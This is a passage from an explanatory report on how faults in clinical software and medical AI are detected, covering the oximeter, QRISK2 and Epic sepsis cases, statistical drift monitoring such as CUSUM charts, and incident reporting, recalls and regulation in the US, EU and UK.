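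The evidence was also easy to play down. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found that 30 of 44 studies reported more overreading in darker skin, but the average error was often small. The evidence of harm was weaker still. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* describes the evidence that undetected low oxygen led to worse treatment for Black patients as suggestive but not conclusive. A regulator that waits for proof of harm may wait for decades, even though a small average error can matter a great deal to a patient whose oxygen is near the level at which doctors give more.

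### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong codes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use such scores to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The company TPP built the calculator into SystmOne, its record-keeping software, which filled in the patient's history automatically. The built-in version lacked some diagnostic codes, and TPP made further errors when translating codes from one classification to another, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*.

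The wrong scores went back to 2009, and TPP identified the cause in April 2016. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed on 12 May that it was investigating, as Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) reports. About 2,500 practices used the software, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. David Geddes estimated in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to those practices, that the average practice might have to review up to about 100 patients. Most errors were small, and the MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to be low. The errors mattered mainly for patients whose score fell on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, which was 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards.

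The fault would have been very hard to detect from patients' outcomes. Suppose the software gave a ten-year risk of 9% to people whose true risk was 12%. If the risk is spread evenly over that time, about 1.2% of them would have a heart attack or stroke each year, instead of the expected 0.9%. By the formula used for the screening site, detecting that difference would require following about 6,800 such patients for a year. No single heart attack would have looked suspicious, because some people with a 9% risk have heart attacks too.

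The online version of QRISK2 worked correctly, and so did the built-in version if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand. Anyone who rechecked an affected patient either way could have seen a different score within minutes, but doctors had little reason to re-enter what the software had already filled in.

### What opacity added to the sepsis case

Singh's team measured the accuracy of Epic's model from its scores and the patients' records, without needing to know how the model calculated the scores. The formula would not have been enough without hospital records. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, therefore overstates the effect of trade secrecy when it says that secrecy prevented independent tests of the model.

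It is also unclear how secret the formula was. Epic said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures and information about training on its website for users. If so, the model was closed mainly to outsiders, and perhaps to doctors who did not know whom to ask, while hundreds of hospitals could inspect it but apparently did not publish what they found.

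Secrecy probably did more harm by keeping the evidence out of public view. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic took the onset of sepsis to be the moment a clinician acted. An outside statistician who had read this in 2018 could have predicted that the model would look better in Epic's tests than on the wards. The model's use of antibiotics as an input was a similar clue. If Epic had published both details, hospitals would have known what to test for, though not how large the error was.

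Oximeters and QRISK2 show that errors can last longer in tools whose working principle is well known than in opaque ones. The regulator took more than 30 years to warn about oximeters, and nobody traced the QRISK2 fault for seven years, compared with about three years for the sepsis model. Tobin and Jubran note that oximeter makers treat their software as a trade secret, so the devices are not fully open, but doctors had known for decades which patients got wrong readings. Three cases are too few to measure the effect of opacity, and they include only errors that somebody eventually found. But they suggest that detecting errors depends more on having outcomes to compare with, and someone willing to act on the comparison, than on knowing the formula.

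An editorial published with the Michigan study warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local validation. Version 2 is more complex, but hospitals have still tested it in the same way as version 1. Complexity does make it harder to find the cause of an error. TPP could trace its fault to particular codes, and the MHRA confirmed the repair by 9 June 2016, about two months after the discovery. Epic took 18 months to develop and release version 2, though the comparison is rough because retraining a model is a bigger job than correcting a table of codes. Wong and colleagues could offer only likely reasons for the poor results of version 1: its use of antibiotics as an input, Epic's definition of sepsis, and patients who differed from those it was built on.

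## Statistical monitoring of a system in use

The Michigan team measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model in a single study. A hospital can also monitor a system throughout its use, by recording the inputs, the outputs and any confirmed diagnoses and testing whether they have changed. Most methods for doing this are designed to detect drift.

### Three kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs, in how common the disease is, and in the link between the inputs and the disease.

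| What changes | Usual name | Example | Detectable without diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | A laboratory reports a blood test in new units | Yes |
| How common the disease is | Label shift | Flu cases rise in winter | Only indirectly |
| The link between inputs and disease | Concept drift | A new variant of a virus causes different symptoms | No |

Concept drift, a change in the relationship between patients' data and the disease, is the hardest kind of drift to detect. A fixed system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so if only this relationship changes, the data, the scores and the number of alerts all look the same as before. To detect the change, the hospital has to compare the system's outputs with patients' actual diagnoses.

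A hospital can estimate label shift from the share of patients the system flags, if it assumes that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If both are 90% and 10% of patients are ill, the system flags 18% of patients. If it later flags 26%, the hospital would estimate that 20% are ill. But the system would also flag about 26% if 10% were still ill and specificity had dropped to 81%, so the hospital can't tell from the share flagged alone which change has occurred.

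Real events often cause several kinds of drift at once. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator. It gives the example of sepsis alerts, which lead to earlier treatment and so can change patients' vital signs, the tests doctors order, and how both relate to the recorded diagnosis. The group suggests checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether patients or equipment have changed, and then how staff record the diagnosis. It regards working out how much of the damage is due to each cause as an unsolved problem.

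### Monitoring without diagnoses

To compare inputs, a hospital stores a reference sample, such as the patients from its silent run, and sets recent patients against it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For every possible value, it computes the share of patients at or below that value in each sample, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. With *n*₀ reference patients and *n*₁ recent ones, it signals a change at the 5% level if the gap exceeds

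1.36 × √((*n*₀ + *n*₁) / (*n*₀*n*₁))

With 1,000 patients in each sample, the limit is 6.1 percentage points, so the test signals a change if 50% of the reference patients were under 60 but only 43% of recent patients are. With 100,000 in each sample, the limit is 0.6 points, so a large hospital will get alarms about changes too small to matter. A hospital that tests 50 inputs will get two or three false alarms per round on average.

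Images have too many pixels to test each one separately, so a hospital can compute an overall distance between the old and new images, using the lists of numbers a network derives from them. It then shuffles the images between the two groups, say 1,000 times, and recomputes the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the images have probably changed.

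A change in the inputs may not affect accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) therefore recommends also monitoring the model's outputs, and proposes an index that compares the model's average confidence on new cases with its confidence on a reference set. A drop in confidence often accompanies a loss of accuracy. However, a network that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong, so steady confidence is only weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

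The simplest output to track is the share of patients the system flags. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images and tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women, although the AI itself was unchanged. Suppose a clinic screens 200 women a day and the system normally recalls 5% of them. The clinic expects 10 recalls a day, and chance typically moves the count by about three, so a tripling to 30 would stand out on the first day.

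The same count is nearly useless for detecting missed cancers. Fewer than 1 in 100 women at screening have cancer, so if the software stopped finding any cancers, the clinic's recalls would fall by less than two a day. The rate can also change when the software is working correctly, for example because an epidemic has made more patients ill.

### Checking a sample against diagnoses

To measure accuracy, the hospital has to obtain the true diagnosis for some patients, including some whom the system cleared. This is expensive when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill and the system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. Missed cases among the roughly 8,900 cleared patients then rise from 10 to 40. If doctors review 500 cleared patients at random, they can expect to find about 0.6 missed cases before the fall and 2.2 after it. The chance of finding at least one before the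 fall is about four in ten, and the chance of finding none after it is about one in nine.

Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing which cases to review, such as those the model is least certain about, because errors often cluster there. This saves work but misses cases where the model is confident but wrong, so a hospital would still need to review some random cases. The hospital could also wait for diagnoses from a cancer registry, which takes less of doctors' time but is slower.

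*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI programs that grade the output of clinical systems. It recommends running such a program repeatedly on a fixed set of cases, which can reveal that the program has changed. It also recommends that clinicians review fresh cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the program still works on current patients. The same two checks would suit a diagnostic system whose maker updates it, with old cases with known diagnoses as the fixed set.

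### The cumulative sum chart

A hospital that checks diagnoses every month needs a rule for deciding when a run of bad results is more than bad luck. A Shewhart chart, the simplest control chart, raises an alarm when a single result falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. It works well for a sudden large change but can overlook a small, lasting one. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess from month to month:

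*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of missed cases in month *t*, *μ*₀ is the number expected, and *k* is an allowance for chance, commonly half the rise worth detecting. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good months does not delay the detection of a later rise. The hospital investigates when the sum exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose a hospital confirms 40 cases of a disease each month and expects the system to miss four of them (10%). The hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which would mean eight misses a month, so it sets *k* to 2 and *h* to 3. Each month it adds the number of misses to the sum and subtracts six. In this example, sensitivity falls after month 4.

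| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The chart signals in month 7. A Shewhart chart would not have signalled, because its upper limit here is between nine and ten misses.

The choice of *h* trades false alarms against delay. For this hospital, the averages are:

| Limit *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay after a fall from 90% to 80% |
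|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 58 years | 3.6 months |

Raising the limit seems to add little delay in this example, but detection takes longer when the fall is smaller. With *h* at 3, a fall from 90% to 85% takes 7.6 months to detect on average. False alarms also add up across charts. A hospital that runs 20 such charts, for different systems or groups of patients, would investigate a false alarm about every six months. All of these delays start from the month the hospital learns the diagnosis, and are calculated on the assumption that it learns of every miss.

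### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring after release is mostly manual, sporadic and late. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health-care tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They want the people monitoring a tool to state in advance how often they will raise a false alarm or miss a real decline, as researchers do in a clinical trial. Control charts do not automatically meet this standard, because people may set the limits from experience.

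Their main test compares performance before release, *M*₀, with performance afterwards, *M*₁. The hospital first chooses the largest decline it will tolerate, *τ*. It then assumes that *M*₀ − *M*₁ is no larger than *τ*, and raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline in sensitivity from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of diseased patients needed in each period is roughly

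*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁ − *τ*)²

For a fall from 90% to 80% with no tolerance, this gives about 155 patients with the disease. If the hospital tolerates a five-point decline, it has to show that the fall is larger than five points, which requires about 620. Where 1% of patients have the disease, finding 620 by random sampling means establishing the diagnosis of 62,000 people after release, and of another 62,000 before release if the earlier study was too small.

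Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs a separate test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. Sequential tests apply a stricter threshold each time the data are checked, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at the stated level. For hospitals with many monitors running at once, Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

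A system's average performance can stay level while it gets worse for women and better for men. Dolin and colleagues therefore also propose comparing the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and whether the system's answers were correct, before and after release. This can detect a decline within a group of patients, but it needs even more data when there are many characteristics.

They suggest using substitutes such as billing codes or early outcomes to reduce the number of confirmed diagnoses needed. They acknowledge that these can be noisy or get worse over time, and Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis is a reason for caution. They list the shortage of confirmed diagnoses as an open problem and do not test the framework on a system in use. Still, stating error rates would make a hospital's reassurance more honest. A small hospital that reported no drift would also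 have to report the size of the decline it could have missed, which would often be large.

### Judging a detector by five other models

A team at Stanford tried to monitor a system without needing diagnoses, by checking whether other models agree with it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this "ensembled monitoring model" on an FDA-cleared program that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. They trained five networks of different designs to do the same job, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. Each network classifies a scan as showing bleeding or not, and the number that agree with the commercial program indicates how far to trust the program's result. The method needs no access to the program's internal workings.

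The team tested it on 2,919 scans from its own institution.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five agreed, the program was wrong on 9% of scans, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed. Still, 138 of the program's 592 errors (23%) occurred when all five agreed. Most of these involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits.

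The missed bleeds matter most. The published counts imply that the program missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and that all five networks also missed 117 of those 532, more than one in five. The networks missed so many of the same bleeds because the same scans were hard for every model. If they had erred independently and each had missed 20% of the bleeds the program missed, all five would have missed only about 1 in 3,000 of them. Fang and colleagues warn that agreement among all five networks on a wrong answer could give a doctor false confidence.

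Shared training data can make this worse. Five networks trained on the NIH chest X-rays might all learn to recognise chest drains and so agree about collapsed lungs for the wrong reason. The team does not know whether the maker of the commercial program used the same public dataset.

Fang and colleagues also estimated whether warnings about doubtful answers would be worth the extra work, assuming that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about. When the program reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy at every rate of disease tested. When it reported no bleed and 30% of patients had one, accuracy rose by a relative 3.4%, and 1.1% of cases were reviewed unnecessarily. When only 5% had a bleed, the relative gain was 0.4%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. The gains and the unnecessary reviews are not directly comparable, since a missed bleed can kill and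 a second look takes minutes. For "no bleed" answers, the proposed rule issues a warning only if all five networks report a bleed, so it would give no warning about scans on which the networks were split.

The team suggests that a hospital could also track agreement over time as a sign of drift, though it could not tell from a fall in agreement whether the commercial program or the five networks had got worse. Stanford HAI adds that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably in part because its training data included too few patients from some groups. A hospital that relied on the monitor might get poorer warnings for the patients who most need them.

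### When treatment changes the outcome

Confirmed outcomes can also mislead if doctors act on the alerts. Suppose a system flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would go into septic shock under usual care, and extra treatment prevents half of those cases. If doctors treat a random half of the flagged patients, 225 go into shock and the system's positive predictive value appears to be 22.5%. If they later trust the alerts enough to treat every flagged patient, it appears to be 15%. The hospital's chart shows a steep decline, even though the model has not changed and its true value, measured under usual care, is still 30%.

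The problem mainly affects systems that predict an event doctors can prevent. Removing a tumour does not change whether it was on the scan.

An AUROC or error rate measured only in untreated patients doesn't represent everyone, because doctors mostly leave patients untreated when the predicted risk is low. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 20% chance of going untreated, for example, would count five times. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that hospitals rarely know these chances, which shift as doctors gain or lose trust in the system. When almost every high-risk patient is treated, the few exceptions also get very large weights.

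Feng and colleagues propose to check calibration instead, by measuring how often the event occurs among untreated patients with a given score. They show that this gives valid results under either of two conditions. One is that the score and other recorded facts account for everything that influences both the treatment decision and the outcome. The other is that the bias stays constant, even if doctors notice things that are missing from the records. For example, suppose patients with a score of 20% would have the event 20% of the time without treatment, but those whom doctors leave untreated have it only 14% of the time. If the 14% later rises to 19% and the six-point bias has not changed, the true risk has risen to 25%. The calculation fails if doctors have become better or worse at spotting the sickest patients, because the bias will have changed.

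The team built a CUSUM chart on this basis. It adds up differences between observed and expected outcomes, estimates the expected values from earlier patients only, and recalculates its limit as the mix of patients changes, so that the chance of a false alarm stays controlled. On records from many hospitals, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a fixed model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated. The method needs some untreated patients at each level of risk, so if doctors trust a system enough to treat everyone it flags, the chart loses power and can take longer to detect that the system has got worse.

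### Drift in the Veterans Health Administration's risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The model is a logistic regression fitted to records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for over five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with admissions and deaths by the following March. The figures below are for the highest-scoring tenth, a cutoff that several VA programmes use.

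| Year of score | Veterans with the outcome | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 10% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 10% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 10% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 10% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 10% | 48% | 14.3% |

Positive predictive value fell by four percentage points, and the study estimates that the score wrongly flagged about 18,000 more veterans at the end than at the start. A hospital tracking the number of alerts would not have noticed the decline, because the VA converts the model's probabilities to percentile ranks, which fixes the share of patients in the top tenth. Overall accuracy would not have revealed it either, since it was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, and the AUROC also remained stable.

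Nearly all of the decline occurred because the outcome became rarer. If the score had captured the same share of outcomes in its top tenth in 2020 as in 2016, positive predictive value would still have dropped to 14.4%. The score ranked veterans about as well as before, but the VA kept flagging the same number of people although fewer went on to be hospitalized or die. Recalibrating the probabilities would not change anyone's rank. Flagging fewer people would raise positive predictive value but would miss more outcomes.

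This also helps explain why retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including office visits, telehealth and blood tests. A monitor comparing inputs would have raised an alarm, but removing the shifted inputs would have been the wrong repair.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the pandemic. The timing only partly supports this, because the largest change came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The outcome period for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals. The study's two shorter comparisons, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, leave out that change.

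The model also became poorly calibrated among the patients at highest risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the same combination of stable ranking and worsening calibration in models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. At the VA, the drift also affected a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but among those who received visits, the proportion whom the score had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

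The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards, so the study cannot show faults in the live data feed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* noted in 2022 that most studies of drift had this limitation because they used research datasets rather than predictions stored while a system was running.

### Faults present from the first day

Change detectors compare the present with a baseline, so they cannot detect a fault that was already in the baseline. The earlier screening system finds 88.5% of cases overall but only 60% of one subtype. With 40 confirmed cases a month, it misses an average of 4.6 from the start. If the hospital uses the first year to set the expected number of misses in the CUSUM formula, it will enter 4.6, and misses at that rate will count as normal for as long as they continue. Comparing inputs or alert rates will not help,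 because neither has changed. Pulse oximeters, for example, read too high in darker skin for decades without any drift.

A change in the mix of patients can reveal a fault that was already there. If more patients arrive with a collapsed lung but no chest drain, the sensitivity of a detector that relies on drains will fall, which may trigger an alarm on the chart.

Some checks do not need a baseline. Dolin and colleagues describe a test of whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 85%, the screening system would pass on overall sensitivity but fail on the subtype, if someone tested the subtype separately. Comparison with other models can also expose an old error if those models do not share it. A hospital can also compare its results with the maker's claims rather than with results from its own first months of use, as the Michigan team did with Epic's model.

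## Incident reports, recalls and the duties of makers and hospitals

A hospital that finds a fault in a system can switch it off, but other hospitals will keep using it until the maker or a regulator tells them about the fault. In the United States, hospitals pass on such findings mainly through adverse-event reports to the FDA. Babic and colleagues explain that the reporting system first covered hardware such as stents and hip implants, and only later software.

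### How a report reaches the FDA

A maker must report within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if the device malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The limit is five days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. According to *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors in outpatient settings don't have to report. Each report goes into a public database as a death, an injury or a malfunction.

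The chest X-ray software in the earlier example often misses small tumours behind the heart. Even if the hospital hears about a missed tumour, it has to decide whether the software contributed, since a radiologist also read the X-ray. The maker then has to decide whether the software malfunctioned. The maker's studies showed a sensitivity of 92%, so it expected the software to miss 8 cancers in 100, and this tumour could be one of those expected misses.

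Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. Software that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease has not necessarily malfunctioned. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but nobody can see this without looking at all 100 together. A report describes only one event, so even if a hospital filed every missed tumour as a malfunction, someone would still have to compare the reports to see the pattern.

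Some problems go unreported. If doctors find a triage program useless, they may ignore it, and neither they nor the maker has to tell the FDA.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, for AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. They found 943 reports for 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown by product code, the four most-reported codes accounted for 82%. They do not explain the difference. By either figure, most of the AI devices had few reports or none.

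The two products with the most reports were a machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood-glucose meter with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their makers may report problems more diligently. The code for software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, such as those showing a stroke, had two reports. By comparison, the commercial program that the Stanford team tested alongside five other networks missed 532 brain bleeds at one institution. Radiologists may have caught most of those bleeds themselves, in which case there was no injury to report.

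All 943 reports lacked the location of the event. This is mostly a general weakness of the database, since 90% of all medical device reports lacked it too. But the gap matters more for AI, because its accuracy depends on local patients and equipment. Without locations, investigators can't tell whether ten reports of missed fractures came from ten hospitals or from one with a new scanner. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports and 22% of device reports overall.

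The headings can also mislead. Both deaths in the data were of people who used the glucose meter, but nothing in either report indicated that the meter was to blame. In another case, a patient had a negative result from a program that analyses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker filed this as an injury but, after investigating, attributed it to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. Conversely, a remote heart monitor had only two reports, both about emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

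In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on all the products it regulates. Device reports moved into it by the end of May, according to Chen. The FDA publishes reports there in real time rather than quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the change also ends support for some of the codes that makers use to classify events. The legal duty to report has not changed. Faster publication helps anyone looking for a cluster of similar reports, but the system still has no record of how often each device is used, so nobody can turn the report counts into error rates.

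Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar answers. These updates could reveal problems that can't be seen in any single patient's case, although makers can only report changes they know about.

### What recalls show

A recall is a maker's decision to correct or withdraw a product, and for software the correction may be an update. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days after authorisation.

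The median probably underestimates how long faults last. The study could count a device authorised in August 2023 as recalled only if its maker acted within a year, so it could not yet include slower recalls of recent products. The median also differs from detection time, partly because a maker may have introduced the fault in a later update.

Makers recalled a larger share of the devices for which they had reported no clinical study.

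| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The last column gives a statistical model's estimates of recall risk for a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it. The raw recall rates differ by a factor of three, but the estimated risks are close together and their intervals overlap almost completely. The model estimates that devices with no information about a study are recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with such information. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues describe this result in their abstract as an increased likelihood of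 recall because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher.

Hardware was much more clearly linked to recalls. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a device and 2.1% of standalone programs. A scanner can overheat or have a loose cable, so many of these recalls were probably unrelated to a wrong diagnosis.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger association. The study matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 had been recalled at least once. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). But the study did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, which may explain part of the gap. The two studies also cover largely the same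 devices, so they are not independent evidence.

Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls, as one device can have several. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance. At the end of the study, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them. Suppose two makers each sell 100 products, 20 of which have a serious fault. If one maker follows up patients and finds 15 of the faulty products, while the other waits for complaints and finds 3, the first will have five times as many recalls but only 5 faulty products still in use, compared with 17 for the second.

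Makers may find most of these faults by means other than incident reports. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. The researchers matched records by product and maker name, so they may have missed some. Devices with European notices were far more likely to be recalled, but this is weak evidence that the notices give early warning, because makers issue them when they correct a product.

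### Duties in the United States

No general US rule requires makers to measure a diagnostic system's accuracy after it is sold. The FDA can order a study of a particular device, and makers must investigate complaints, but a maker that receives none can meet its obligations without checking any of the system's outputs against patients' diagnoses.

The FDA has done more to make updates easier. A maker normally needs new clearance for a significant change to its software. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can get approval for certain changes in advance by describing them, how it will test each one and what new risks they might bring. The maker of the chest X-ray software could, for instance, get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners if its sensitivity on a fixed test set stayed above 90%. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans on 18 August 2025, according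 to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan can shorten the time between finding a fault and repairing it, but it doesn't require anyone to look for faults.

Broader guidance on managing AI devices from design through use has moved more slowly. The FDA published a draft in January 2025, then put the final version on the "B-list" of its 2026 guidance plans, which MedTech Dive describes as documents the agency could finalise depending on resources. Even final guidance would not bind makers the way a regulation does.

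The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. The American Hospital Association replied with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and the American College of Radiology also sent comments. In November 2026, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, announced an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that he did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of participating hospitals. Until the method exists, American hospitals will have to devise their own.

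ECRI has also opened its reporting network, which dates from 1972, to errors involving AI. Unlike the FDA's system, it accepts reports about any AI tool used in care, including chatbots and programs that take notes during consultations, and about errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. Reporting is voluntary, so the network will also miss errors that nobody notices.

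### Duties in the European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnostic decisions generally needs a check by an outside body. Some older products, however, can stay on sale under earlier rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Makers must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10 days and a serious threat to public health within 2 days. They must also publish or file regular safety reviews, at least every two years for most diagnostic software and every year for riskier products.

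European law comes closer than American law to covering errors that are visible only across many cases. Makers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. A parallel regulation for laboratory tests also covers a significant rise in wrong results compared with the test's stated performance. But a fault present from the start may cause no rise, and makers cannot count missed cases they never hear about.

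The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk, which adds duties for hospitals as well as makers. Makers will have to build in logging and have a plan for monitoring their systems in use. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee each system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and inform the maker if they think it poses a risk. As passed in 2024, the Act gave medical devices until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, which is the more likely deadline to plan for. A month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, so the duties could also shrink.

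Public information about faults in the EU is scattered across national websites. Ren and colleagues used software to collect safety notices from these sites and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant notices, had 179, covering 39 of the 903 devices. Chen notes that makers have had to register devices in a shared European database since 28 May 2026. The part of the database for incident reports did not become compulsory on that date.

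### Duties in the United Kingdom

Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. Makers now need a surveillance plan for each device and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days. Larger changes may follow from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up in September 2025.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses and 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such a call are more likely than others to want change, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion.

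The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones. Regulators would monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval, and the public could look up incidents involving a particular device. The Commission also proposes staged authorisation for new models.

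HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds several measures that address hidden errors more directly. Makers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for reporting any decline. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems, and could fine makers that break the law. The Commission also found that many makers self-declare their AI software as Class I, the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about its risks. It recommends a new classification system.

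The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not create a legal duty, and most of the detail is not yet settled. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps: draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027, and a full timetable by spring 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA is also using the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for trying out rules with makers and hospitals, to test ways of monitoring devices after release.

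### What hospitals do

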